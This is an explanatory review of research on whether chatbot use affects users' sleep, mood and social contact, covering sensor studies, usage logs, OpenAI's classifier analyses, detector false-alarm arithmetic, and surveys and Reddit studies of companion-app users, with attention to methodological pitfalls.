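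Combining different populations can also make a model seem more successful than it is. In *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study*, Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues gave Garmin watches to 187 students in the Netherlands and 95 patients of an outpatient clinic in Germany. Their model detected depression from the watch data alone with an AUC of 0.82, but a model that used only where each person was recruited reached 0.78.

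The reason is that 86% of the patients met the study's cutoff for depression, compared with 25% of the students. The watch model could therefore do well by distinguishing students from patients, perhaps by their sleeping hours. Adding the watch data to the recruitment site raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.85, so the watch may have contributed some information that the site did not. But the watch model's AUC of 0.82 had an uncertainty range of 0.75 to 0.96, which includes both of those figures. Hehlmann and colleagues say the imbalance between the two groups limited their ability to train on one and test on the other, which would have been the more informative test.

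### Why the predictions don't carry over

The most basic difficulty is that the same behavior, such as staying at home, means different things for different people. Müller and colleagues note that a distance short for a 22-year-old in a city may be long for a 78-year-old in the country. Their separate models for different groups could have adjusted for age and location but did no better. This suggests that the important differences are more personal, such as someone's job or who they live with.

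Missing data can also mislead a model. In Müller and colleagues' student sample, having fewer GPS records was one of the best predictors of depression. The app made a record when it detected a change of location, so fewer records could mean that a student was moving less, or that the phone was off or the app had stopped working. A model that learns to treat gaps as a sign of depression will make errors about people whose phones produce gaps for other reasons.

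Researchers often deal with missing data by excluding people, which changes who is in the study. Kim and colleagues excluded 63 of their 158 participants, 52 of them because they had not agreed to have their app use monitored. Hehlmann and colleagues excluded anyone with less than half the expected data, which removed many of the patients in particular. Only six of the 42 studies that Shen and colleagues reviewed reported how much data was missing.

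Devices also differ in what they record and how they record it. Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, tried to combine a study of people with schizophrenia and related disorders with a study of university students. They had to drop Bluetooth, ambient light and call records because these were missing from one of the datasets or recorded in incompatible ways. In the patient dataset, the separate values for walking and running were all zero. A model trained on that dataset would have learned nothing about walking, and a model trained on the student data might have made predictions as if none of the patients ever walked.

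Finally, the questionnaires used to check the predictions also contain errors. If a questionnaire put 20% of the people in each of two equally large groups in the wrong one, even a model that classified everyone correctly would score only 0.8 in balanced accuracy. Such errors limit how well any model can appear to do. They can explain a drop from one sample to another only if the questionnaire is less reliable in the second sample or the studies used different ones. In GLOBEM, for example, the first year's weekly survey lacked the scale used in later years, so the researchers substituted another.

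### Would personal models do better?

Defenders of sensor-based prediction accept much of this and conclude that models should be personalized to each user. If Carla always spends her evenings at home, one more doesn't help predict her mood, but a week at home could help predict the mood of someone who usually goes out. *PULSE* (2026) cites research across several countries in which population-wide models inferred mood poorly, while models personalized within a country could do much better.

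Some of that advantage may come simply from learning a person's usual mood. If Dev is usually in a low mood, a personal model can predict "low" every day and usually be right, without detecting any of the changes a developer would want to know about. A personal model is useful only if it predicts mood more accurately than guessing that the person feels the same as usual.

*From Detection to Forecasting*, by Gala, Sprigler and colleagues, compared personal and general models directly. It used years of phone data and weekly questionnaires from 121 Dartmouth students to forecast which of four symptom levels a student would report the following week.

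| Forecasting method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predict the mildest level | about 0.63 |
| Patterns in the student's own past levels | 0.708 |
| Best model trained on that student alone | 0.744 |
| Best model trained on other students | 0.777 |

The general models performed best, and further training on a student's own data usually made them worse. For example, a linear model's score dropped from 0.772 to 0.732. Even several years of data from one student provide little to learn from.

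This doesn't show that a person's own baseline is useless, because the general model already had a recent one. It was given the student's questionnaire scores from the previous four weeks along with the phone data, so 0.777 doesn't measure what phone data alone can predict. Gala and colleagues found that forecasts were most accurate for students whose symptoms hardly varied. The best model identified only about a third of the weeks in which students reported severe symptoms.

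Adler and colleagues also found mixed results. Models trained on patients and students together were more likely to make useful predictions than models trained on one study, which gives some support for pooling data. Personalizing the models improved only the prediction of stress among the patients.

*Evaluation of Changes in Depression, Anxiety, and Social Anxiety* (Meyerhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides the best support here for tracking changes from a person's own baseline. The study followed 282 US adults for 16 weeks and compared changes in each person's phone data with changes in their symptoms. When people began visiting fewer and less varied places, their depression tended to get worse. The overall correlation was −0.17, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in how depression changed.

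The link differed greatly between groups. It was strongest, at −0.36, among people who had depression, generalized anxiety and social anxiety together, and −0.20 among those with depression and generalized anxiety. Among the 88 people with minimal symptoms, no change in the phone data had a significant link to later depression. Changes in generalized anxiety had no significant link to the phone data in any group.

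Meyerhoff and colleagues emphasize that changes in the phone data came before changes in depression, while changes in depression did not predict later changes in the phone data. But each sensor reading covered the two weeks before a questionnaire, the same period the questionnaire asks about. Mood could therefore have changed at the same time as movement and only been recorded afterward. The finding is still useful for monitoring, but it is weak evidence that staying in makes people depressed or that a phone gives advance warning.

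So far, personal baselines seem to work best in people who are already unwell, though they make sense in principle. A chatbot company would mostly be looking for changes in people who started out well, and these people probably resemble the group with minimal symptoms more than the group with several disorders.

### Mood scores in people who use chatbots

Müller and colleagues, Meyerhoff and colleagues and the GLOBEM project all collected their data before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Models trained on data from that period reflect how phone use related to mood at the time. In the GLOBEM data, unlocking the phone more often at night was among the strongest correlates of depression. If someone now picks up their phone at two in the morning to chat with an AI, a model trained on those data could rate them as more depressed even if their mood hasn't changed.

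The opposite error is also possible. In Meyerhoff and colleagues' most unwell group, people who spent more time in apps that require active use, such as messaging and email, tended to become less depressed, perhaps because they were in touch with other people. Using a chatbot app also involves typing messages, so a model that counted it as messaging might predict that someone who was withdrawing from friends would become less depressed.

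As with sleep, a large sample helps only if chatting doesn't change the measurement. If a chatbot made 5% of its users depressed and their scores rose by 0.25 SD, the difference between depressed people and others in the national sample, the average score of all users would rise by about 0.01 SD. Researchers would need roughly 100,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, and a few extra phone unlocks a night could produce a larger change without anyone feeling worse. Before using such a score, they would have to give the same mood questionnaire to people who chat a lot and people who rarely do, and check that the same score goes with the same answers in both groups.

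## What developers' usage records show

A chatbot company has usage logs for everyone who uses its product, including people who would never join a study. The logs go back to the day each person signed up, but they don't include data from wearable sensors.

### What a service records

The company receives the text of users' messages, typically with a time and an account attached. It can use the times and accounts to work out when someone uses the product, how often and roughly for how long.

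Developers' usage records could provide indirect evidence of users' sleep, social contact and mood. Messages at three in the morning could indicate lost sleep, long chats every evening could indicate evenings without other people, and the text of the messages could indicate mood. Users sometimes report such things directly, as when one writes that she hasn't left her flat all week.

Automatic records have an advantage over memory. In *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens with rates of use by sex*, adolescents used phone apps for an average of five hours a day, two hours more than they had estimated.

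Still, session length depends on a rule the company chooses, just as features from sensors depend on chosen rules. Suppose Nora sends one message at 10:00 p.m. and the next at 10:25. She had one 25-minute session if the company ends sessions after 30 minutes of silence, but two sessions of almost no length if it ends them after 15. She may have spent the gap reading the reply or washing the dishes, and the length of the reply doesn't help much in guessing which. *ShareChat* (2025), a paper on a dataset of chatbot conversations, found almost no correlation (0.034) between the length of ChatGPT's replies and how long users took to write back.

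A log also describes an account or a device, which may not correspond to one person. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* collected keystrokes from the devices of 3,363 young chatbot users. Eight were listed as one year old, either because their parents had entered the wrong birth year or because someone else in the family was using the device.

The text of conversations is hard to interpret because people change what they use a chatbot for. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by users. Compared with conversations with the older GPT-3.5 model, those with GPT-4o were 19% more likely to be about mental health, 33% more likely to be about health, and half as likely to be about programming. A company tracking the share of mental-health conversations would have seen it rise, perhaps only because people had come to trust the product with more.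 Topics also vary by device. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that health was the leading topic on phones at every hour of the day. A shift from computers to phones could therefore look like growing worry about health.

### Young people's use at night

Some of the best objective figures on young people come from Aura, a parental monitoring app that records what children type and in which app. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) used Aura's data on 6,488 people aged 4 to 17, collected between September 2024 and April 2025. Five of the eight authors worked for the company that makes the app.

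About a third of the sample (2,072) used a generative AI app at least once. The minutes below are daily averages for those users, and the last column is a share of the whole sample.

| Time of day | Mean | Median | Heaviest user | Ever used AI then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School hours, 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 0.71 min | 0.04 min | 91 min | 21.3% |
| After school, 3 to 10 p.m. | 1.24 min | 0.08 min | 123 min | 25.5% |
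| Night, 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. | 0.56 min | 0 min | 84 min | 12.5% |
| Whole day | 2.37 min | 0.18 min | 173 min | 31.9% |

The median user spent 11 seconds a day on generative AI apps. The mean was 13 times higher because a few people used them heavily, some for more than 40 minutes a day. Use was even more uneven at night. Seven out of eight participants never used generative AI at night in about 141 days of data per person, while one averaged 84 minutes a night.

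These figures are probably too low. For most apps, Maheux and colleagues counted only time spent typing, not time spent reading replies. They also had no data on young people's use of chatbots in a browser or by voice.

For comparison, Contemporary Pediatrics' *Adolescents average 50 minutes of smartphone use during school nights* (2026) reports on a study that tracked 657 adolescents, with an average age of 15, through an app on their Android phones. They used their phones for an average of 50.1 minutes between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on school nights, including 32.7 minutes on social media, which included YouTube. Just over half used their phones at least once between midnight and 4 a.m.

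AI users aged 15 to 17 in the Aura data typed for an average of 0.44 minutes at night. Even if they spent ten minutes reading for every minute of typing, the total would be about five minutes, a tenth of the phone use in the other study. The two studies differ in their samples and the hours they cover, and chatbot use has probably grown since early 2025, but chatbots could hardly have reduced the average teenager's sleep by much at that time. If they did harm at night, they probably harmed a small number of heavy users, which an average would not show.

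Neither study measured sleep. A chatbot company also can't see what its users do in other apps. If a teenager spends twenty minutes at midnight with a chatbot instead of on TikTok, the company's records show twenty more minutes of late-night use, even though her bedtime hasn't changed.

### Night-time use as a proxy for lost sleep

A message sent at 3 a.m. is good evidence that someone was awake then, but much weaker evidence that they lost sleep, as some of the invented users described earlier show.

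Dev, the night worker, chats during his break at three in the morning and sleeps soundly from nine until five, so his log contains a lot of night-time use that does him no harm. Carla's insomnia would keep her awake at three with or without a chatbot, but a developer couldn't tell from her log whether the insomnia or the chatbot was keeping her up.

Other errors make the chatbot look better than it is. If Nora moves from her phone to a laptop at midnight, her night will appear to end then unless she is signed in on both devices. A sensor on her phone would miss the laptop use either way. If Ben switches to a rival company's chatbot and it keeps him up until two, the first company's records will show his late nights ending.

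For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected donated histories from 766 people who also filled in a depression questionnaire. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for everyone else. The two groups had similar numbers of conversations, with medians of 101 and 106, so the timing of use provided some information about symptoms that the amount of use did not.

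Over 100 conversations, about a year's use for a typical participant, this is the difference between 14 late-night conversations and 10. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations. If the shares were normally distributed, night-time use alone would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of about 0.60, not much better than guessing (0.50).

Sehgal and colleagues say they can't establish why people used ChatGPT at night. The possible reasons they list include insomnia, anxious rumination, loneliness, caregiving and shift work. The questionnaire includes a question about trouble sleeping, so people who sleep badly score higher on it whether or not they are otherwise depressed. Some of the association could arise because these people are also more likely to be awake at night.

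Measuring night-time use as a share of all conversations creates another difficulty, because the share can rise when night-time use does not. Suppose Ana has 20 conversations a week, 18 for her office job and two late at night. If she loses the job and the work conversations stop, her night-time share rises from 10% to 100%, even though she still has two late-night conversations a week. Losing a job can also make people depressed, so depression could be associated with night-time share even if nobody changes how they spend the night.

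A more defensible way to use the log is to find the longest gap between messages each day. Someone who writes at 1 a.m. and again at 5 a.m. can't have slept for more than four hours in between, so the longest gap is an upper limit on unbroken sleep. This works for Dev as well as for people who sleep at night, but it assumes that one person uses the account and that no message is automated. Many people send only a message or two a day, and for them the limit is too high to be useful. But if a heavy user's longest gap is under five hours for weeks, they are almost certainly sleeping too little or waking up often. The log still wouldn't show whether the chatbot was the reason.

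Comparing products by hour doesn't solve this. *ShareChat* reports that activity on ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, follows much the same curve over the day and is lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. It attributes the resemblance mainly to users' daily routines.

### What OpenAI found in the text

OpenAI has published the largest analysis of emotional conversations with a chatbot. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, gives the total as nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, apparently counting classifications rather than conversations.

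Each classifier is a question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five broad ones test for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If the answer to any of these is yes, the model also answers related questions from a list of 20 narrower ones, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or whether the chatbot used a pet name. No human read the conversations, and the system kept only the answers.

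The study covered people who talked to ChatGPT aloud using Advanced Voice Mode. The researchers classed anyone who ranked among the feature's 1,000 most active users on any day as a "power user" and followed them from then on. They compared this group with a random sample of other voice users and invited both groups to take a short survey. They received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users.

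Even among power users, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but some in the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered them more often than others.

That last result, which links logs to people's own reports, is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. It rests on about 400 people, because the researchers could use only those who had answered the survey and held most of their conversations in English. The survey also asked mostly about ChatGPT itself, such as whether losing access would be upsetting. Only one of its 11 questions concerned life outside the conversation, asking whether using ChatGPT had changed people's desire to interact with others. The study therefore gives some evidence that people who talk to ChatGPT as a friend also think of it as one, but it can't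 show whether they see fewer people.

Phang and colleagues also found that most power users' rates stayed flat or fell over time, while a small group's rose. The researchers say they can't tell whether the model or something else in those users' lives, such as a major event, explains the increases. The decreases are also hard to interpret, because people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use.

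Comparing products by their logs can mislead, because users may choose a product for the kind of conversation they already want. In an earlier batch of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers for emotional cues triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In a four-week trial that ran alongside the analysis, researchers assigned people to voice or text, and the classifiers did not trigger clearly more often for voice users. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

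### Rare conditions and false alarms

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious trouble in their conversations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), in a given week:

- about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania
- about 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT
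- about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

These appear to be the latest such figures OpenAI has released. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

The estimates are based on signs in users' messages, not diagnoses, and do not show what caused them. Any product with 800 million users will have many users with psychosis or mania. Determining whether ChatGPT adds to that number would require knowing how many of the same people would have been ill without it.

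Conditions this rare are also very hard to detect reliably. Suppose a detector has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have the condition, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning that it correctly passes over 95% of those who don't. Most medical tests would be respectable with those numbers. Out of a million users, 0.07% is 700 people:

true cases flagged = 0.90 × 700 = 630

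false alarms = 0.05 × 999,300 = 49,965

The detector flags about 50,600 people, of whom only 630, or one in 80, have the condition. It misses another 70 who have it. Across 800 million users, it would flag 40 million people a week.

Almost everything depends on the specificity:

| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 630 | 49,965 | 1.2% |
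| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 5.9% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one healthy user in 1,600. If it ran every week at 95% specificity, and each week's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 93% of healthy users at least once within a year.

OpenAI makes a similar point in a footnote, comparing the task to testing for a rare disease. It doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its own system, so the figures above are only an illustration.

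The depression study provides a practical example of a detector for a far more common condition. Sehgal and colleagues trained models to identify people with at least moderate symptoms from their language, and the best had an AUC of 0.591. It found 49% of the people with such symptoms, and 34% of the people it flagged had them, compared with 25% of the whole sample. Sehgal and colleagues consider the model too weak for screening.

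A company can estimate the total number of affected users by subtracting the expected false alarms, without knowing which flags are right. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. For example, a detector with 90% sensitivity might flag 0.10% of users. If it wrongly flags 0.037% of healthy users, the true figure is 0.07%. If it wrongly flags 0.08%, the true figure is 0.022%, less than a third as high. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its numbers, and that later estimates may not be comparable with these.

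False alarms also complicate comparisons between models. With the 95% detector, a model that doubled the rate of psychosis among its users, from 0.07% to 0.14%, would raise the share of flagged users from 5.06% to 5.13%. A company with millions of users could easily detect that change, but the same change would appear if the new model led people to write in a way that set off slightly more false alarms. Phang and colleagues note a related problem with classifiers applied to the chatbot's messages, which a model with a warmer personality can trigger regardless of what the user does.

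### Judging use by a measure made from use

Suppose a company wants to know whether heavy use harms sleep, and it counts a week as bad if the user sent any message after 11 p.m. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect on anyone's sleep, and that every user's conversations each have a 10% chance of falling after 11 p.m. Someone with one conversation a week will have a bad week 10% of the time, and someone with 30 will have one 96% of the time. The company would find a very strong link between heavy use and poor sleep solely because of how it defined a bad week.

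This is circular, because the same messages determine both how much someone uses the product and how well they seem to be doing. The problem is easy to spot in the example, but it can also arise in more careful work. A classifier that checks every message and marks the whole conversation if any message triggers it will mark long conversations more often. If each message has an independent 1% chance of triggering it by mistake, it will wrongly mark about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotionally dependent even if they weren't.

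Phang and colleagues recognized this problem in their analysis of the trial, where the classifiers checked messages one at a time. They recalculated the scores as if they had drawn the same number of messages from each long conversation. The heaviest users' scores fell somewhat relative to the rest, but the general pattern stayed the same. For the 3 million conversations on the platform, they used the model to classify each conversation as a whole. Corrections like these remove the arithmetic part of the problem, but the data still show only what people say to ChatGPT, not how they live.

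Usage records also don't show why people stop using the product. The entries end in the same way whether someone has made new friends and lost interest or has become too depressed to get out of bed.

Circular measures can also make a product change look like a success. OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. If sessions get shorter, the reminders have changed how people use ChatGPT, which may be worth doing. But if OpenAI also measured well-being by session length, it would have to conclude that its users were better off, even if they all spent the time watching videos instead.

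Developers can measure an outcome such as sleep with something other than their own product, as Microsoft did in a study of its search engine. *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues, 2017) covers 31,793 people who had agreed to let Microsoft link their Bing searches to data from its fitness wristband. The wristband recorded how long they spent in bed on more than 3 million nights. Bing's records showed how fast they typed, because Bing received each keystroke separately in order to suggest searches.

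After two nights in a row with less than six hours in bed, people typed 4.8% more slowly than after two longer nights, and their speed took six days to recover. After a single short night, the difference was 1.2%. Wrist-worn devices recorded sleep and the server recorded typing, so the two were measured independently.

Althoff and colleagues studied how sleep affects performance and didn't test whether searching the web affects sleep. Their study was observational, and an illness could both shorten someone's sleep and slow their typing. But linking a chatbot's logs to data from users' watches in the same way would at least show whether people who chat late, including people like Dev, sleep less.

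*Cognitive Performance Measurements and the Impact of Sleep Quality* (2025), a two-month study that compared phone typing with data from a sleep-tracking ring, proposes typing as a continuous measure of cognitive performance. Typing speed would be a poor substitute for the watch as a measure of sleep, though. In Althoff and colleagues' model, the time of day changed typing speed by 18% and the time since waking by 19%, while the length of the previous night's sleep changed it by only 5%. Someone who types slowly to a chatbot at two in the morning may have slept badly the night before, but the hour is a more likely explanation.

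## Surveys and follow-up studies of chatbot users

Usage logs only record conversations, so researchers mostly have to ask chatbot users about their sleep, mood and time with other people. A single survey rules out few alternative explanations for what users report. Following the same people for a year rules out more, and comparing them with similar people who don't use the product can rule out still more.

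### A single survey of Character.AI users

Character.AI is a platform where people chat with AI characters, such as fictional heroes, romantic partners or therapists. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used the platform for more than a month. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants rated six statements about their lives, such as "I feel lonely", from 1 to 7. Their well-being score was the average of these ratings, with those for negative statements reversed.

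The share of people using the platform for companionship depended on how the researchers measured it. When participants had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described the relationship in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who also shared chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship.

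By all three measures, companionship went with lower well-being among people who used chatbots equally intensively:

| Measure of companionship | Difference in well-being | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use | −0.48 | −0.70 to −0.25 |
| User's own description | −0.32 | −0.47 to −0.17 |
| Share of companionship in chat histories | −0.27 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

Based on the models' other figures, the first two rows appear to be gaps in points on the 1-to-7 scale, and the third appears to be the difference associated with one standard deviation more companionship in the chats. A gap of 0.48 points is roughly a third of a standard deviation.

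In the full sample, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, by about 0.27 points per standard deviation of intensity. But the intensity score includes agreement with the statement "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots", and contented people may agree with that more readily. The link disappeared in the analysis of chat histories and among people whose main reason for using chatbots was companionship, though the other two measures of companionship did not show this difference.

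A rival explanation is that lonely people seek companionship from chatbots. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to choose companionship as their main reason for using them, and they had much lower well-being. In a model that included the size of people's social circles, the gap for companionship users was 0.22 points instead of 0.48. That model left out intensity of use, which may explain some of the drop, but social isolation probably accounts for a good part of the original gap. The well-being measure also partly captures isolation, since three of its six statements concern loneliness, support from others and belonging.

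Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't establish cause and effect. It asked people only once, so it can't show that anyone became lonelier. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is stronger than the data justify.

### Following 439 users for a year

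In *Living with AI Companions*, the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, probably including many people from its earlier study, and surveyed them again about 12 months later. Only 439 answered the second time. Most of the others had stopped using Prolific, so the researchers couldn't contact them.

When this many people drop out, the average can change even if no one's answers do. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. People with lower well-being at the start were more likely to return, so at least some of the fall comes from the change in who answered.

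The researchers' main models avoid this mistake by comparing each returning person's later well-being with their starting level. To correct for dropout, the researchers also used the first survey to estimate how likely each person was to return, then added a term based on that estimate to the models. This can't correct for reasons to leave that the first survey didn't record.

People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and they also used them more for companionship. But their initial intensity did not directly predict their later well-being once the model included starting well-being and current use (−0.03 SD, confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). More intensive current use was associated with lower well-being, by 0.08 SD for each standard deviation of intensity.

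The paper's title says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being, but the evidence depends heavily on two answers people gave in the same survey. As a check, the researchers simulated people's use at points between the surveys by blending the two measurements. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier measurement. This could mean that any harm comes from recent use, or that people chat more when they already feel bad.

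### Does less human contact explain the link?

Zhang and colleagues argue that companions lower well-being by taking time away from other people. This is a claim of *mediation*, meaning that one thing affects another by way of a third. To estimate an effect of this kind, researchers estimate each of its two steps and multiply them. For intensity of use, in standard deviation units, the steps were:

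use → time with people: −0.17

time with people → well-being: 0.14

effect by way of contact: −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024

If chatbot use causes people to see others less, and seeing others less lowers their well-being, this effect lowers well-being by about 0.03 points on the seven-point scale for someone whose use is one standard deviation above average.

The paper's abstract describes lower contact as the main explanation for the link between chatbots and well-being, but the figures don't support this. Of the total link of −0.084, −0.06 remained after accounting for contact, so contact explains only about 28% of it. The researchers seem to rely on the remaining part no longer being statistically significant. But it only narrowly missed significance, and among the 331 people still using chatbots it was larger (−0.11) and significant. In that group, contact explained about a sixth of the link.

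The multiplication also depends on the strong assumptions that chatting reduces contact, that reduced contact then lowers well-being, and that no third factor is responsible for either step.

The study can't show which change came first, because it measured time spent with people only in the second survey. It shows that heavier users saw people less than lighter users did, but not whether they saw people less than before. Suppose Carla takes a remote job in a new city. She sees fewer people, starts chatting in the evenings and feels worse. Her answers would support the mediation claim even if the move caused all three changes. The contact question also includes coworkers, so working from home would lower her answer even if she saw her friends as often as before.

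By randomly assigning people to use a companion chatbot, researchers could measure its effect on social contact, but not the effect of social contact on well-being. People would still differ in contact for other reasons, such as illness or a breakup, and those could affect their well-being directly.

### Does loneliness come before or after the chatbot?

More frequent surveys can help show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They tested whether changes in social use of chatbots predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted changes in use.

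Whether chatbot use predicted loneliness depended on how loneliness was measured. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Both results could be right, since feelings of isolation may change within months while a person's wider sense of connection declines more slowly. But a single question gives noisier answers, and the researchers urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. Exploratory analysis allows more freedom to choose measures and models after seeing the data, so a result that appears on only one measure needs repeating.

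The researchers also tracked major life events, such as breakups and moves, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). This accounts for some of the most obvious confounding, but it wouldn't catch a slowly developing depression that leads someone to talk to a chatbot more and, a few months later, to report feeling isolated. In that case, the chatbot use would precede the isolation without causing it.

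*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. Such results are compatible with a long-term increase in loneliness. A user could feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the year if those conversations replaced evenings with friends.

### Reddit posts before and after Replika

Researchers usually survey people who have already started using a chatbot, but old social media posts can provide a record from before. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums, to study users of the companion app Replika. They identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything they posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika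 forum.

They compared the Replika users with three groups of people who posted in forums on other topics: chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, and films or cute animals. If Replika users changed more than the ChatGPT group, for example, an interest in AI alone would be a poor explanation for the difference.

The groups differed from the start, so the researchers matched them using *propensity scores*. A propensity score is a person's estimated probability of belonging to one group rather than another, based here on how often they posted, which words they used, and how much of their earlier writing showed signs of loneliness, depression or other distress. The researchers sorted people into 100 bands by score and compared Replika users with others in the same band. After they discarded bands with too few people, 70 bands and 1,984 Replika users remained. The remaining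 groups differed by at most 0.23 SD on any characteristic used for matching, just under the conventional limit of 0.25.

They then compared how the two groups changed over time, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose posts expressing loneliness rise from 3% to 4% of all posts among Replika users, and from 3% to 3.2% among similar people. The estimated effect is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes trends that affect both groups, such as a rise in loneliness across Reddit.

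The table gives the study's estimates of how much more each kind of language increased among Replika users, apparently in percentage points:

| Language suggesting | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with other forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |

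The paper also gives relative differences, which look much larger. Lonely language was 63% to 106% higher among Replika users than in the other groups. Both sets of figures can be correct if lonely posts are rare. In absolute terms, the increase is about one more lonely post in every 170 to 230.

Matching can only use what people reveal on Reddit. If Ben joins a Replika forum a week after his wife leaves him, and has never mentioned his marriage online, the study may match him with someone whose marriage is fine. He may also have started using the app long before his first post in the forum. Perhaps he only joined because an update upset him, as the removal of erotic role-play upset many Replika users.

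### What a lonely post means

The study measures users' language, so its findings depend on how well that language reflects how users feel. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier for loneliness on posts from a forum for lonely people. For depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts, they used classifiers from earlier research that had been trained on forums about those subjects. The classifiers were about 90% accurate on similar posts that weren't used in training. But a post can resemble one from a loneliness forum without its author being lonely. For example, "I used to cry myself to sleep until I met my Replika" contains words that a lonely person might use, even though it describes past distress.

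The researchers set each user's start date as their first post in a Replika forum, where people often discuss companionship, loneliness and loss. They collected users' entire posting histories and don't mention removing the Replika forums, so some of the change after that date may reflect a new topic of conversation. A fairer test would count only posts in forums that people had used both before and after the start date.

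The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who described changes that the posts could not show. One said that Replika was enough for her and that she no longer saw a need for friends. Another had run out of things to talk about with a friend and used a chatbot to practice for a conversation with them. These accounts show two ways a companion might affect someone's social life, but not how common either is.

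### An app whose users improved

Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) found changes in the opposite direction among users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot from the New York company Slingshot AI. Their study, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 people who began using Ash between January and June 2026. Each user answered one question per topic at the start and again four weeks later.

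| Outcome | Start | Week 4 | Change in SD units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep quality (0 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.02 | 0.26 |
| Satisfaction with relationships (1 to 9) | 4.50 | 5.03 | 0.25 |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 4.96 | 5.46 | 0.20 |
| Days leaving home in the past week | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
| Belief in having special abilities (1 to 4) | 2.19 | 2.18 | −0.02 |

The last question checked for an inflated self-image, a harm that some critics fear from chatbots that flatter their users. The average didn't change.

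Three of the four authors list Slingshot as an affiliation, and all four disclose payment or funding from the company. The study's main weakness, though, is that it had no control group, so there is no way to know how these people would have done without Ash. The change of season could have helped, for example. If most users live in the northern hemisphere, people who joined between January and June answered the second time when the days were usually longer and warmer, which may have led them to leave the house more.

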